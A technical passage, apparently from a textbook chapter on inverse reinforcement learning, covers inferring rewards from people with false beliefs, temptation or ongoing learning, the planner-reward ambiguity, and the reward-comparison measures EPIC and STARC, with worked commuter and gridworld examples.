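The hand-tuned reward matched 42.7%. Switching among the three probabilistic methods changed the result by less than one percentage point, while adding the sparse parameters to the network raised it by about four. The maximum margin method was consistently worse. RHIP's lead over maximum entropy in the last row has a p-value of 0.051, and its lead in the overlap between predicted and actual routes was not significant. The engineers chose their training settings using these nine cities, so the figures may be slightly inflated.

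For car journeys worldwide, the hand-tuned reward matched 42.8% of held-out routes and the full RHIP model matched 49.6%. The study reports this gain of nearly seven percentage points as a relative improvement of about 16%. The largest model predicted new trips better than models with a tiny fraction of its parameters, so it did not simply memorise its training trips.

The sparse reward did worse than the linear one on another measure, negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the routes people actually took. With RHIP, the linear reward scored 3.9 on held-out trips in the nine cities, and the sparse reward scored 26.7. The sparse reward ranked the right route first more often but gave far too little probability to other routes. Adding the neural network brought its score down to 2.9, though the worldwide version of that combination scored 8.2. This may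 not matter for recommending a single route, but an analyst who wanted to know how strongly drivers prefer one road to another would need accurate probabilities.

The held-out trips come from the same fortnight and mostly the same roads as the training trips, so they test for overfitting to particular journeys but not for permanent mistakes in the map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives an example from Nottingham, where the map marks a segment as private property because it has a gate, although the gate never closes and drivers go through it. The sparse model learned a large positive correction for that segment, which cancels the penalty for private roads and produces the right recommendation. The correction does not show that drivers prefer gated roads, and if the owner closed the gate, the model would keep sending drivers there.

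## Allowing for false beliefs, learning and mistakes

A woman walks to a café that closed for good yesterday. She may want coffee and not know about the closure, or she may know about it and enjoy the walk. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and IRL researchers both infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. So far the analyst has also assumed that those beliefs are true, which here would lead to the conclusion that she enjoys the walk.

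Suppose the woman is soft-optimal with $\lambda=1$. The walk has reward $-1$, a coffee has reward $c$, and she believes with probability $q$ that the café is open. The log-odds of her setting out are then $qc-1$. If she has an 80% chance of setting out, $qc$ must be 2.39, but we can't infer $q$ and $c$ separately from her behaviour. An analyst who assumes the woman knows the café is closed can't attribute the trip to coffee, and so infers that she likes the walk.

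| What the analyst assumes she believes | Inferred reward | Chance she sets out if told it is closed | Chance she sets out if told it is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly open | Coffee 2.39, walk −1 | 27% | 80% |
| It is open with probability 0.5 | Coffee 4.77, walk −1 | 27% | 98% |
| It is certainly closed | Walk 1.39, coffee unknown | 80% | Unknown |

An Alignment Forum essay by Steinhardt and Evans gives other cases that an analyst can easily misread. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong packet, or may want the side effects. An algorithm monitoring the keyboard could mistake someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it for someone who enjoys resetting passwords. Forgetting is particularly hard to model because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

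### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

The obvious remedy is to infer the person's beliefs as well as her reward, but her behaviour may not separate the two, because an action is more attractive when its outcome is either better or more likely. One commuter trusts the trains, while another remembers years of strikes and expects half her journeys to fail. In long-run value, being at work is worth 5 more than being at home to the first commuter and 10 more to the second. If both have a reward of −4.72 for setting out and −1.61 for staying at home, both set out on 80% of mornings.

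Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit this trade-off with a prior on how accurate the person's beliefs are. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, their method adds up

$$\log\hat\pi(a\mid s;r,\hat p)+w\log\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$$

and looks for the reward $r$ and believed transition probabilities $\hat p$ that make the total largest. The first term measures how well they explain her choice. The second measures how well her supposed beliefs predicted what happened next, and the weight $w$ sets how much that matters. When $w$ is near zero, the method can explain any choice by supposing that she expected something wonderful to come of it.

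Wei and colleagues tried three weights on a grid of 25 cells, using 100 trajectories of an expert walking to the top right corner. With a weight of 0.001, the fitted beliefs included many diagonal moves, which the grid did not allow and which tended to point towards the goal. Weights of 0.5 and 10 produced fewer of these moves. The method also expresses the reward as a share for each cell. The goal's true share was 1, but the method estimated it at 0.21 with the lowest weight and just over 0.4 with the other two, with most of the remainder on neighbouring cells.

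Wei and colleagues report that their algorithms did better than the alternatives in six of nine settings with simulated robots. But the experts in these tests had no false beliefs, so the results support the prior only for people who understand their surroundings. Giving the prior a high weight would be a mistake for the woman outside the closed café. The paper leaves biased human demonstrators to future work.

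### Temptation and procrastination

People also depart from their own plans. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a common model of this, a person divides the value of an outcome by $1+kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is a constant. With $k=1$ and delays in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. If both payments are 30 days further away, the preference reverses, because $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 after 30 days counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

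Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed an inference method that allows for false beliefs and for discounting that leads people to change their minds. They distinguish *naive* people, who don't foresee these changes, from *sophisticated* people, who do. In their example, Alice is naive. She sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The method calculates how probable the observed route is under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise.

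Alice's route makes little sense for a consistent planner. If she wanted a doughnut, another branch of the same chain was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Under the method, then, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. If a noodle shop on Beth's way turns out to be closed, she may have made her detour because she was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

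In a third example, the same person ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A method that doesn't model time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' method gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the person took a detour to avoid temptation on the one visit there.

They compared these conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated four explanations for a new route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker yielded to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who had not seen the earlier choices, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, as the method predicted. For the three-visit example, 54% of 50 people thought that the walker preferred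 the café, with a stated margin of 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with the judges is evidence that the method models how onlookers reason, but onlookers can misjudge preferences, and the walkers were drawings with no real preferences to check against.

Procrastination misleads ordinary inference more than the doughnut does, because each day of delay adds misleading evidence. Suppose a tedious task gives Alice a utility of −1 on the day she does it and 2.5 the day after. With $k=1$, doing it today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. If she is naive, she plans every morning to do it tomorrow and only does it on the last possible day.

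Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference models on a similar problem with a nine-day deadline. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, its estimate jumped back to about its starting value, because the model treated the whole episode as noise. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

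### People who are still learning

Someone new to a city may eat at several bad restaurants before finding one she likes, and an analyst who treats each meal as a considered choice will misread her tastes. But learning can also reveal preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a choice between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the outcomes become random, a person who understands this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices don't show which fruit she prefers. But a newcomer who doesn't know this, gets an apple and repeats the action probably likes apples.

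Their method follows a simulated learner for each candidate reward:

1. Start with the learner's initial estimate of each action's value, which Giles and Chan set to zero.
2. Calculate how likely this learner would be to produce the next recorded trajectory, and adjust the candidate's probability accordingly.
3. Work out what rewards she would have received along that trajectory if the candidate were right.
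4. Update her estimates using those rewards, and go on to the next trajectory.

The method can even distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan tested four such rewards, using 500 trajectories in each of ten runs. A simulated person with fixed behaviour gave no information about which reward was correct, but when noise was fairly low, the method eventually identified it almost with certainty from the learner's changing behaviour.

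This replaces the ambiguity in the feasible reward set with an assumption about what the learner expected at the start. The commuter, for example, might learn by moving her estimate for each action towards the reward she receives plus 0.9 times her estimate for the next state. A newcomer who is happy to set out and expects nothing from any action would then behave exactly like one who dislikes the journey and expects 5 more from either action at work, because the shaping terms cancel in every update. An analyst can therefore tell the commuter's two rewards apart only by knowing what earlier experience had led her to expect.

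Ignoring learning altogether is much worse than getting the details of the learning rule wrong. Giles and Chan used a slippery 25-cell grid with two reward cells, each worth between 0 and 4. This gave 25 possible rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. After 181 trajectories from a learner, an analyst who assumed fixed behaviour gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Assuming learning when the behaviour was fixed did about as badly. But for a learner midway between two standard rules, a wide range of incorrect settings still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

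The early trajectories caused the largest errors, which shrank as the learner's behaviour stabilised. Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. All their learners were simulated, so the experiments don't establish which learning rule fits real people.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an analyst can recover without a detailed learning rule. It first considers a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can predict her best choice by copying her last one. Suppose each meal is worth between 0 and 1, and a diner's first 100 meals fall short of always eating at the best restaurant by a total of 10. Copying her then falls short by at most 11.

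The observer cannot, in general, infer how strongly the diner prefers one restaurant to another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the reward, there is some no-regret learner for which the method's average error does not shrink. If the diner quickly settles on the best restaurant, her choices look the same whether the others are nearly as good or far worse. If she instead keeps choosing noisily, and her estimates of each restaurant converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by counting her visits.

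### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The methods above all start from a short list of possible biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong consider an analyst who has no such list and must infer the behavioural model along with the reward. They call this model the *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The analyst knows the policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

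Far too many pairs do. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy, so the policy alone doesn't rule out a single reward. For a commuter who always goes to work and stays there, these three pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | Implied account of the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She likes everything she does |
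| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always chooses the worst |

The analyst can reverse any sensible explanation in the same way. If a planner with some biases and a reward $R$ explain her behaviour, then so do the opposite planner and $-R$. Someone who wants to help her would do opposite things depending on which explanation they accepted.

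A second environment doesn't remove this ambiguity, though a well-chosen one can often remove the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is correct. When the road closes, the commuter adopts a new policy, and the analyst can split that policy into a planner and a reward in all the same ways. This ambiguity can also do more harm. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows on her behalf, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Without assumptions about the planner, the machine can't rule that reward out.

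### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a pair can also produce the policy with a few more instructions, which apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table are close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

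Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair people would recognise as correct is considerably more complex than this minimum. They argue that a correct planner has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the planner would have to include the reason this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work on rationality haven't produced a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

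There is a serious objection to the conjecture. The intended pair may be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people do act by planning, badly, for things they want, the shortest program for their behaviour might run the intended planner on the intended reward. The three degenerate pairs would then have to contain the intended pair to reproduce the policy, so they would be slightly longer than it. Everything Mindermann and Armstrong prove is compatible with this.

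One answer is that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks about how far each choice falls short of what would be best for her. A program that produces both the behaviour and these shortfalls should be longer than one that produces the behaviour alone. However, if the shortest program for the behaviour already computes the intended pair along the way, producing the shortfalls as well adds almost nothing to its length. The answer therefore assumes the point in dispute, unless there is separate evidence that no short program can derive the biases from the behaviour. The evidence offered is that nobody has found such a program, which is weak because nobody has had a complete human policy to work from.

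The objection shows that the conjecture is unproved, but it doesn't show that simplicity is a good guide in practice. Suppose the reversed pair needs ten more bits than the intended one. A prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit would then favour the intended pair by about 1,000 to 1. But those ten bits depend on the programming language. In a language built around minimising costs, the reversed pair might be shorter, and someone would have to tell the machine whether the number it had found was a cost or a reward. The shortest description of a brain may also not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. It might contain one part that makes the person reach for the doughnut and another that makes them regret it, and simplicity doesn't determine which part a helpful machine should serve.

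Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions* that behaviour alone can't supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Soft-optimality is one such assumption, and it rules out all three pairs in the table, although it may be wrong in other ways.

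### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

Every practical model of behaviour is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the three standard models. Small examples show that the same sort of error can affect the three models very differently.

An analyst who assumes perfect planning can treat almost none of a person's behaviour as a mistake. If a commuter sets out on 80% of mornings and stays at home on the others, the assumption implies that both actions are optimal, so the analyst concludes that she is indifferent between them. The analyst would reach this conclusion even if she had stayed at home only because she overslept on a few mornings.

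If the analyst only wants to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model can work even when the person's mistakes don't follow the exponential rule, as long as she takes the best action in each state more often than any other. The model assumes that the most common action is the best one, so the inferred reward still leads to the right actions. The sizes of the rewards may still be wrong.

The soft-optimal model can fail even when people usually choose the best action. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train or go to a station from which ten equally good trains leave. Going to the station is worth 1 more, and a Boltzmann-rational traveller does so 73% of the time. A soft-optimal traveller would get an extra $\log 10=2.30$ from having ten equal options. An analyst who assumes soft-optimality would conclude that going to the station is worth 1.30 less than the direct train, and recommend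 the direct train. Confusing the two models made very little difference for the commuter, who had two actions everywhere.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities work differently. Suppose the true values are $\gamma$ and $p$, but the analyst uses $\hat\gamma$ and $\hat p$. For any chosen $v$, the formula for the feasible set then gives a reward that differs from one of the correct ones by

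$$\sum_{s'}\big[\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat\gamma\,\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,v(s').$$

If $v$ is zero everywhere, the error disappears. Otherwise it grows in proportion to $v$, which the behaviour doesn't limit. Suppose the analyst thinks the commuter's discount factor is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. With a $v$ of 0 at home and −5 at work, the error subtracts 2 from the reward for every action that leads to work. The inferred reward fits her routine perfectly under the wrong discount factor. But anyone who plans with that reward and the true discount factor will conclude that she should go home and stay there, even though going to work is optimal under every correct reward.

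A smaller error in the discount factor can produce the same wrong advice, for example if the analyst assumes 0.89 and $v$ is −200 at work. However, that requires rewards in the hundreds for a person whose choices suggest differences of 1 or 2, and most priors would rule them out. A small error is therefore dangerous mainly when the analyst has no other reason to bound the rewards.

Some errors are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who behaves in every environment as if soft-optimal for a slightly different reward. The learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual sampling error. Misjudging how noisy the expert is only multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. This does not change the best policy, but it could matter for a robot that adds the inferred reward to one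 its designer specified. The result does not cover the woman at the café, since no single reward explains her trips both before and after she learns about the closure.

Experiments also suggest that the kind of error matters. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a less wrong model reduces them. They also report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that mistakes about which options the person had can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, an analyst who wrongly believes that the commuter owns a car, and sees that she never drives, would naturally infer that she hates driving.

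An inferred reward can be wrong even when the model predicts behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what she does on 99% of days. A theory that includes the goal but gets the timing of her work wrong on two days predicts less accurately, but is much closer to what she wants. More detailed records might help, since a person working towards a goal probably goes about the task differently from one who enjoys it, but the analyst would have to know which details to look for.

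### Learning the biases from data

A neural network might learn people's biases if no one can write them all down. Rohin Shah tried this with Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in a 2019 paper that he discussed in an interview with Filan. They trained a network representing the planner, together with the rewards, to reproduce behaviour in many small gridworlds. The behaviour came from simulated people who were overconfident or underconfident about their actions succeeding, were short-sighted, or used one of the two kinds of hyperbolic discounting.

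To get past the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that each simulated person used the same planner in every gridworld. They also tried two further assumptions separately. The first was that the person was close to optimal, so they trained the planner network on optimal behaviour and then let it adjust to the person's. The second was that the true reward was known in half the gridworlds, so they learned the planner from those and kept it fixed while inferring the remaining rewards.

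They judged each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by following it. Without either of the further assumptions, the average was about zero, which is what a random reward would earn. With either one, the method did better than assuming that people were optimal or Boltzmann-rational, but only slightly. But in that comparison every method used the same kind of planner network, which introduced large errors that assuming a Boltzmann-rational person and using an exact planner would have avoided. On average, knowing half the rewards was only a little better than assuming near-optimality, which surprised Shah.

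Outside simulations, it is also hard to find situations in which a person's true reward is known. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of a prize and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. This works for people who weigh probabilities correctly, but the people being studied may not.

By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that a Boltzmann model is a reasonable default, since it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher probability. He still expected it to go wrong when people repeatedly make the same mistake, because the model then has to treat the mistake as something they want.

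### Learning from people who all fall short

An analyst may know roughly how good people are at a task without knowing what mistakes they make. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this knowledge in place of a behavioural model. For each demonstrator, the analyst sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far that person's total reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. For instance, if a trainee takes the slow road and her limit is 2, the method rules out any reward under which that road falls more than 2 short of the best route.

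Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires the demonstrators to cover enough different behaviour between them, and the declared limits to be nearly exact where it matters. A reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, so the method picks the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be worse.

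Tests of the new method used a 400-cell grid with 20 portals, each of which moved a traveller to another cell. In the harder test, each simulated demonstrator understood only one portal and ignored the others. The policy that was optimal under the new method's inferred reward fell short by 0.39 with one demonstrator and by 0.04 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. That method pools all the trajectories, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal.

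In a second experiment, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on their responses and checked how often it scored a correct response above one with at most one error. It did so 75% of the time with all five demonstrators. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from giving every response the same score.

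In both experiments, the researchers designed the demonstrators' mistakes. The method depends heavily on the declared limits. If an analyst declares a limit of 0.1 for someone who falls short by 0.3, the method discards the true reward, and further demonstrations cannot recover it. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

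## Checking an inferred reward before using it

Held-out trajectories from the same environment can reveal overfitting but can't distinguish between the rewards in the feasible set. The standard score for such a test is the *log loss*, where lower is better. The analyst computes it by taking minus the logarithm of each recorded choice's probability under the inferred reward, then averaging over all the choices.

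Suppose the commuter sets out on 80% of mornings, and the analyst scores three rewards on a long held-out record. Two are the familiar ones, one with $v=0$ and the other with $v(\text{work})=5$. The third also sets $v=0$, but the analyst inferred it from only five mornings. The commuter happened to set out on three of those, so this reward predicts that she sets out 60% of the time. Then the road closes, and she still tries to set out on 80% of mornings.

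| Reward | Log loss at home, road open | Log loss at home, road closed |
|---|---|---|
| $v=0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $v(\text{work})=5$ | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| Fitted to five mornings | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The open-road data show that the third reward is worse than the others, although it takes about 73 held-out mornings for the gap to reach twice its standard error. No number of open-road mornings will separate the first two rewards, but about three mornings with the road closed will. An analyst who compared the second and third rewards by held-out score alone would choose the second, which gives by far the worst forecast of the closure.

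Observing someone in a changed environment can distinguish only between rewards that predict different behaviour under that change. Both of the commuter's rewards predict that she will set out on 78% of mornings if she can no longer leave work, so observing her under that rule would not show which is right. The test should therefore change whatever will be different when the analyst uses the reward. An analyst who can't run experiments may have records of days with strikes or roadworks, and should hold out those days for testing instead of a random selection.

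### Training a policy on the reward

Another common check is to train a policy on the inferred reward and watch how it behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that a good reward can fail because the training went badly, while a bad one can pass because its faults don't matter in the test environment. For example, if a person prefers A to B to C, and the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B, the trained policy goes to A and the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the person's least preferred option.

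The change can be subtler than a missing destination. In one of their small gridworlds, the same route is best under two different rewards as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, a longer route becomes best under one of them, because that reward has a large penalty for falling off a cliff beside the original route.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A benchmark's designer knows the true reward, but comparing it number by number with the inferred one works badly. If we treat each of the commuter's two rewards as a list of four numbers, the straight-line distance between them is 6.7. Reversing the sign of every number in the first reward gives the reward of someone who wants the opposite of everything she wants, yet its distance from the first is only 5.6.

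A useful measure has to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. Gleave and colleagues proposed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the analyst fixes in advance. Raising the potential of a state changes both the first term and the average, and the changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by differences in scale.

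In the commuter example, the EPIC distance between the two rewards depends heavily on the choice of coverage. Suppose both rewards depend only on the state and the action, and the random states and actions are drawn uniformly. If the coverage includes only the four transitions that can happen on the open road, the distance is 0. If it gives equal weight to all eight combinations of state, action and next state, including setting out and ending up at home, the distance is 0.90.

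EPIC's guarantee has the same condition. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the *regret*, the return lost by acting on the wrong reward, provided the coverage includes every transition that the optimal policies for the two rewards would make. Open-road coverage leaves out the failed journey, so the bound does not apply when the road is closed. With full coverage, the bound holds in any environment with these states and actions, but it is loose. For the commuter's first reward, it is at least 1,800 times the EPIC distance, while the most she could lose on the closed road by staying at home is 13.9. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.008.

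### What STARC adds

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities. A STARC distance (for *standardised reward comparison*) removes S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, work out its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

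This is the action's advantage over following $\pi$. If $\pi$ tosses a coin every day, the commuter's two rewards give the same list:

| Action | Reward with $v=0$ | Reward with $v(\text{work})=5$ | Advantage over the coin toss, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out from home | −0.22 | −4.72 | 0.56 |
| Stay at home | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.56 |
| Stay at work | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Leave work | −2.30 | 2.70 | −0.97 |

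The next step divides the list by its length, so that doubling every reward makes no difference. The last step measures the distance between the two results. On the open road the distance is 0. The distance is 2, the largest possible, if the road to work is closed, the commuter starts at home, and a failed attempt has the same reward as a successful one. It is that large because the two rewards rank her two remaining actions in opposite orders. An analyst should calculate the distance in the environment where the reward will be used.

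The guarantee concerns any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where the inferred reward $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ on the advice of the inferred reward can therefore lose at most a certain share of everything that was at stake, and that share shrinks in proportion to the distance. A matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, shows that some such switch really does lose that much. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The theorems show that the constants exist, but an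 analyst who wants a guarantee in numbers still has to work them out.

EPIC has neither property under this definition of regret. Its bound on regret scales with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the person's choices make little difference. Suppose two rewards both value a sunny day at 100 but disagree completely about home and work. If half of all days are sunny, their EPIC distance is about 0.02 with full coverage, because they agree about the weather, which accounts for most of the variation in both rewards. But the commuter can't affect the weather, so following the wrong reward loses everything she could have gained. STARC removes the sunshine term because that term cancels out of every advantage.

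Skalse and colleagues tested EPIC and STARC on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, and found correlations with regret of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for STARC. EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 with a badly chosen way of scaling and measuring, so these details can matter more than the choice between EPIC and STARC.

Both measures get harder to use as environments grow. Exact EPIC needs every transition, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as feasible only in small environments, and larger ones require sampling. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping scored 0.90 instead of 0, because noise can only add to the estimate. A reward with an extra target scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward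 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected even the first, whose true distance is 0.

### Low error, high regret

Averaging over test data hides errors on rare transitions, and a planner may choose those transitions much more often than they appear in the data. Suppose an inferred reward is correct except on one transition, which it overrates by 10, and that transition makes up one in 10,000 of the test data. The average error is only 0.001, but if the planner can repeat the transition, it may do so many times, and the reward will be 10 too high each time.

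Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this fault, called Mirage, for a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with rewards that several methods learned from synthetic data. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three kinds of coverage, and the true return (less negative is better) of new policies trained on it.

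| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

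An expert never goes near the mirage, so Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's transitions. Random movement rarely gets there either. Mixing the two policies reveals the difference because the expert gets round the wall and the random policy then wanders off course. Mirage was designed to mislead, so it shows that a small measured error can accompany a very large regret, but not how often this happens with learned rewards.

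The adversarial IRL rewards failed even though nobody designed them to. The policy trained alongside the state-only reward scored −5.4, almost as good as a policy trained on the true reward, but a new policy trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. The inferred reward was adequate for the transitions that the first policy made and poor elsewhere. Good behaviour by a policy trained alongside a reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward is good, and the analyst should train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward, as in the experiment with the disabled ant.

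The last column also shows the rollout method's other weakness, which is that its results depend on the training as well as the reward. With the wall moved, policies trained on the true reward did worse than policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons. No reward can be more accurate than the true one, so the difference must come from the training.

### When nobody knows the true reward

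Outside benchmarks, there is no true reward to compare an inferred one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards inferred by different methods or from different data, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This helps guard against errors specific to one dataset or training run, but not against errors caused by an assumption that all the methods share. For example, if every method sets the reward for staying put to zero, they can all make the same mistake of inferring that a commuter loves travelling to work.

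The analyst can instead check the particular forecast or recommendation they need. Rawat and Rust compare simulating a government policy before adopting it to crash testing a car. The forecast or recommendation is reliable only if all the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour agree on it, at least roughly.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which hypothetical changes have this property. Their general test is another matrix calculation that uses only the old and new transition probabilities and the proposed change to the rewards, but for common kinds of change the answer is known in advance:

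| Change | Example | Share of mornings she sets out, or tries to |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount to a reward | A bonus of 1 for each morning she sets out | 84% under every compatible reward |
| Remove an action | She can no longer leave work | 78% under every compatible reward |
| Multiply one action's reward | A subsidy halves the cost of setting out | 80% if $v=0$, 89% if $v(\text{work})=5$ |
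| Change where an action leads | The road to work closes | 80% if $v=0$, 4% if $v(\text{work})=5$ |

The policies in the first and third rows work very differently, although they look alike. The bonus is the same for everyone, but half the cost of setting out is 0.11 under one reward and 2.36 under the other. Under a compatible reward that makes setting out pleasant, halving the reward for setting out would make her do it less. Even adding a constant to every reward is no longer harmless, because it changes what half of a reward is. To use the fixed amount, the analyst must know what the bonus is worth to her in the units of the inferred rewards.

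In his bus study, Rust varied the cost of replacing an engine to predict how often Zurcher would do it. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show that the data alone can determine the answer if the cost rises by a known amount, but not if it rises by a percentage, for instance because wages go up.

The question of how one group would behave with another's rewards, such as one generation with another's tastes, also has a unique answer only in special cases. Even a unique forecast of behaviour doesn't guarantee a unique answer about how much better off people would be. However, van der Laan and colleagues show that an analyst can predict what happens when the person becomes more or less careful, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

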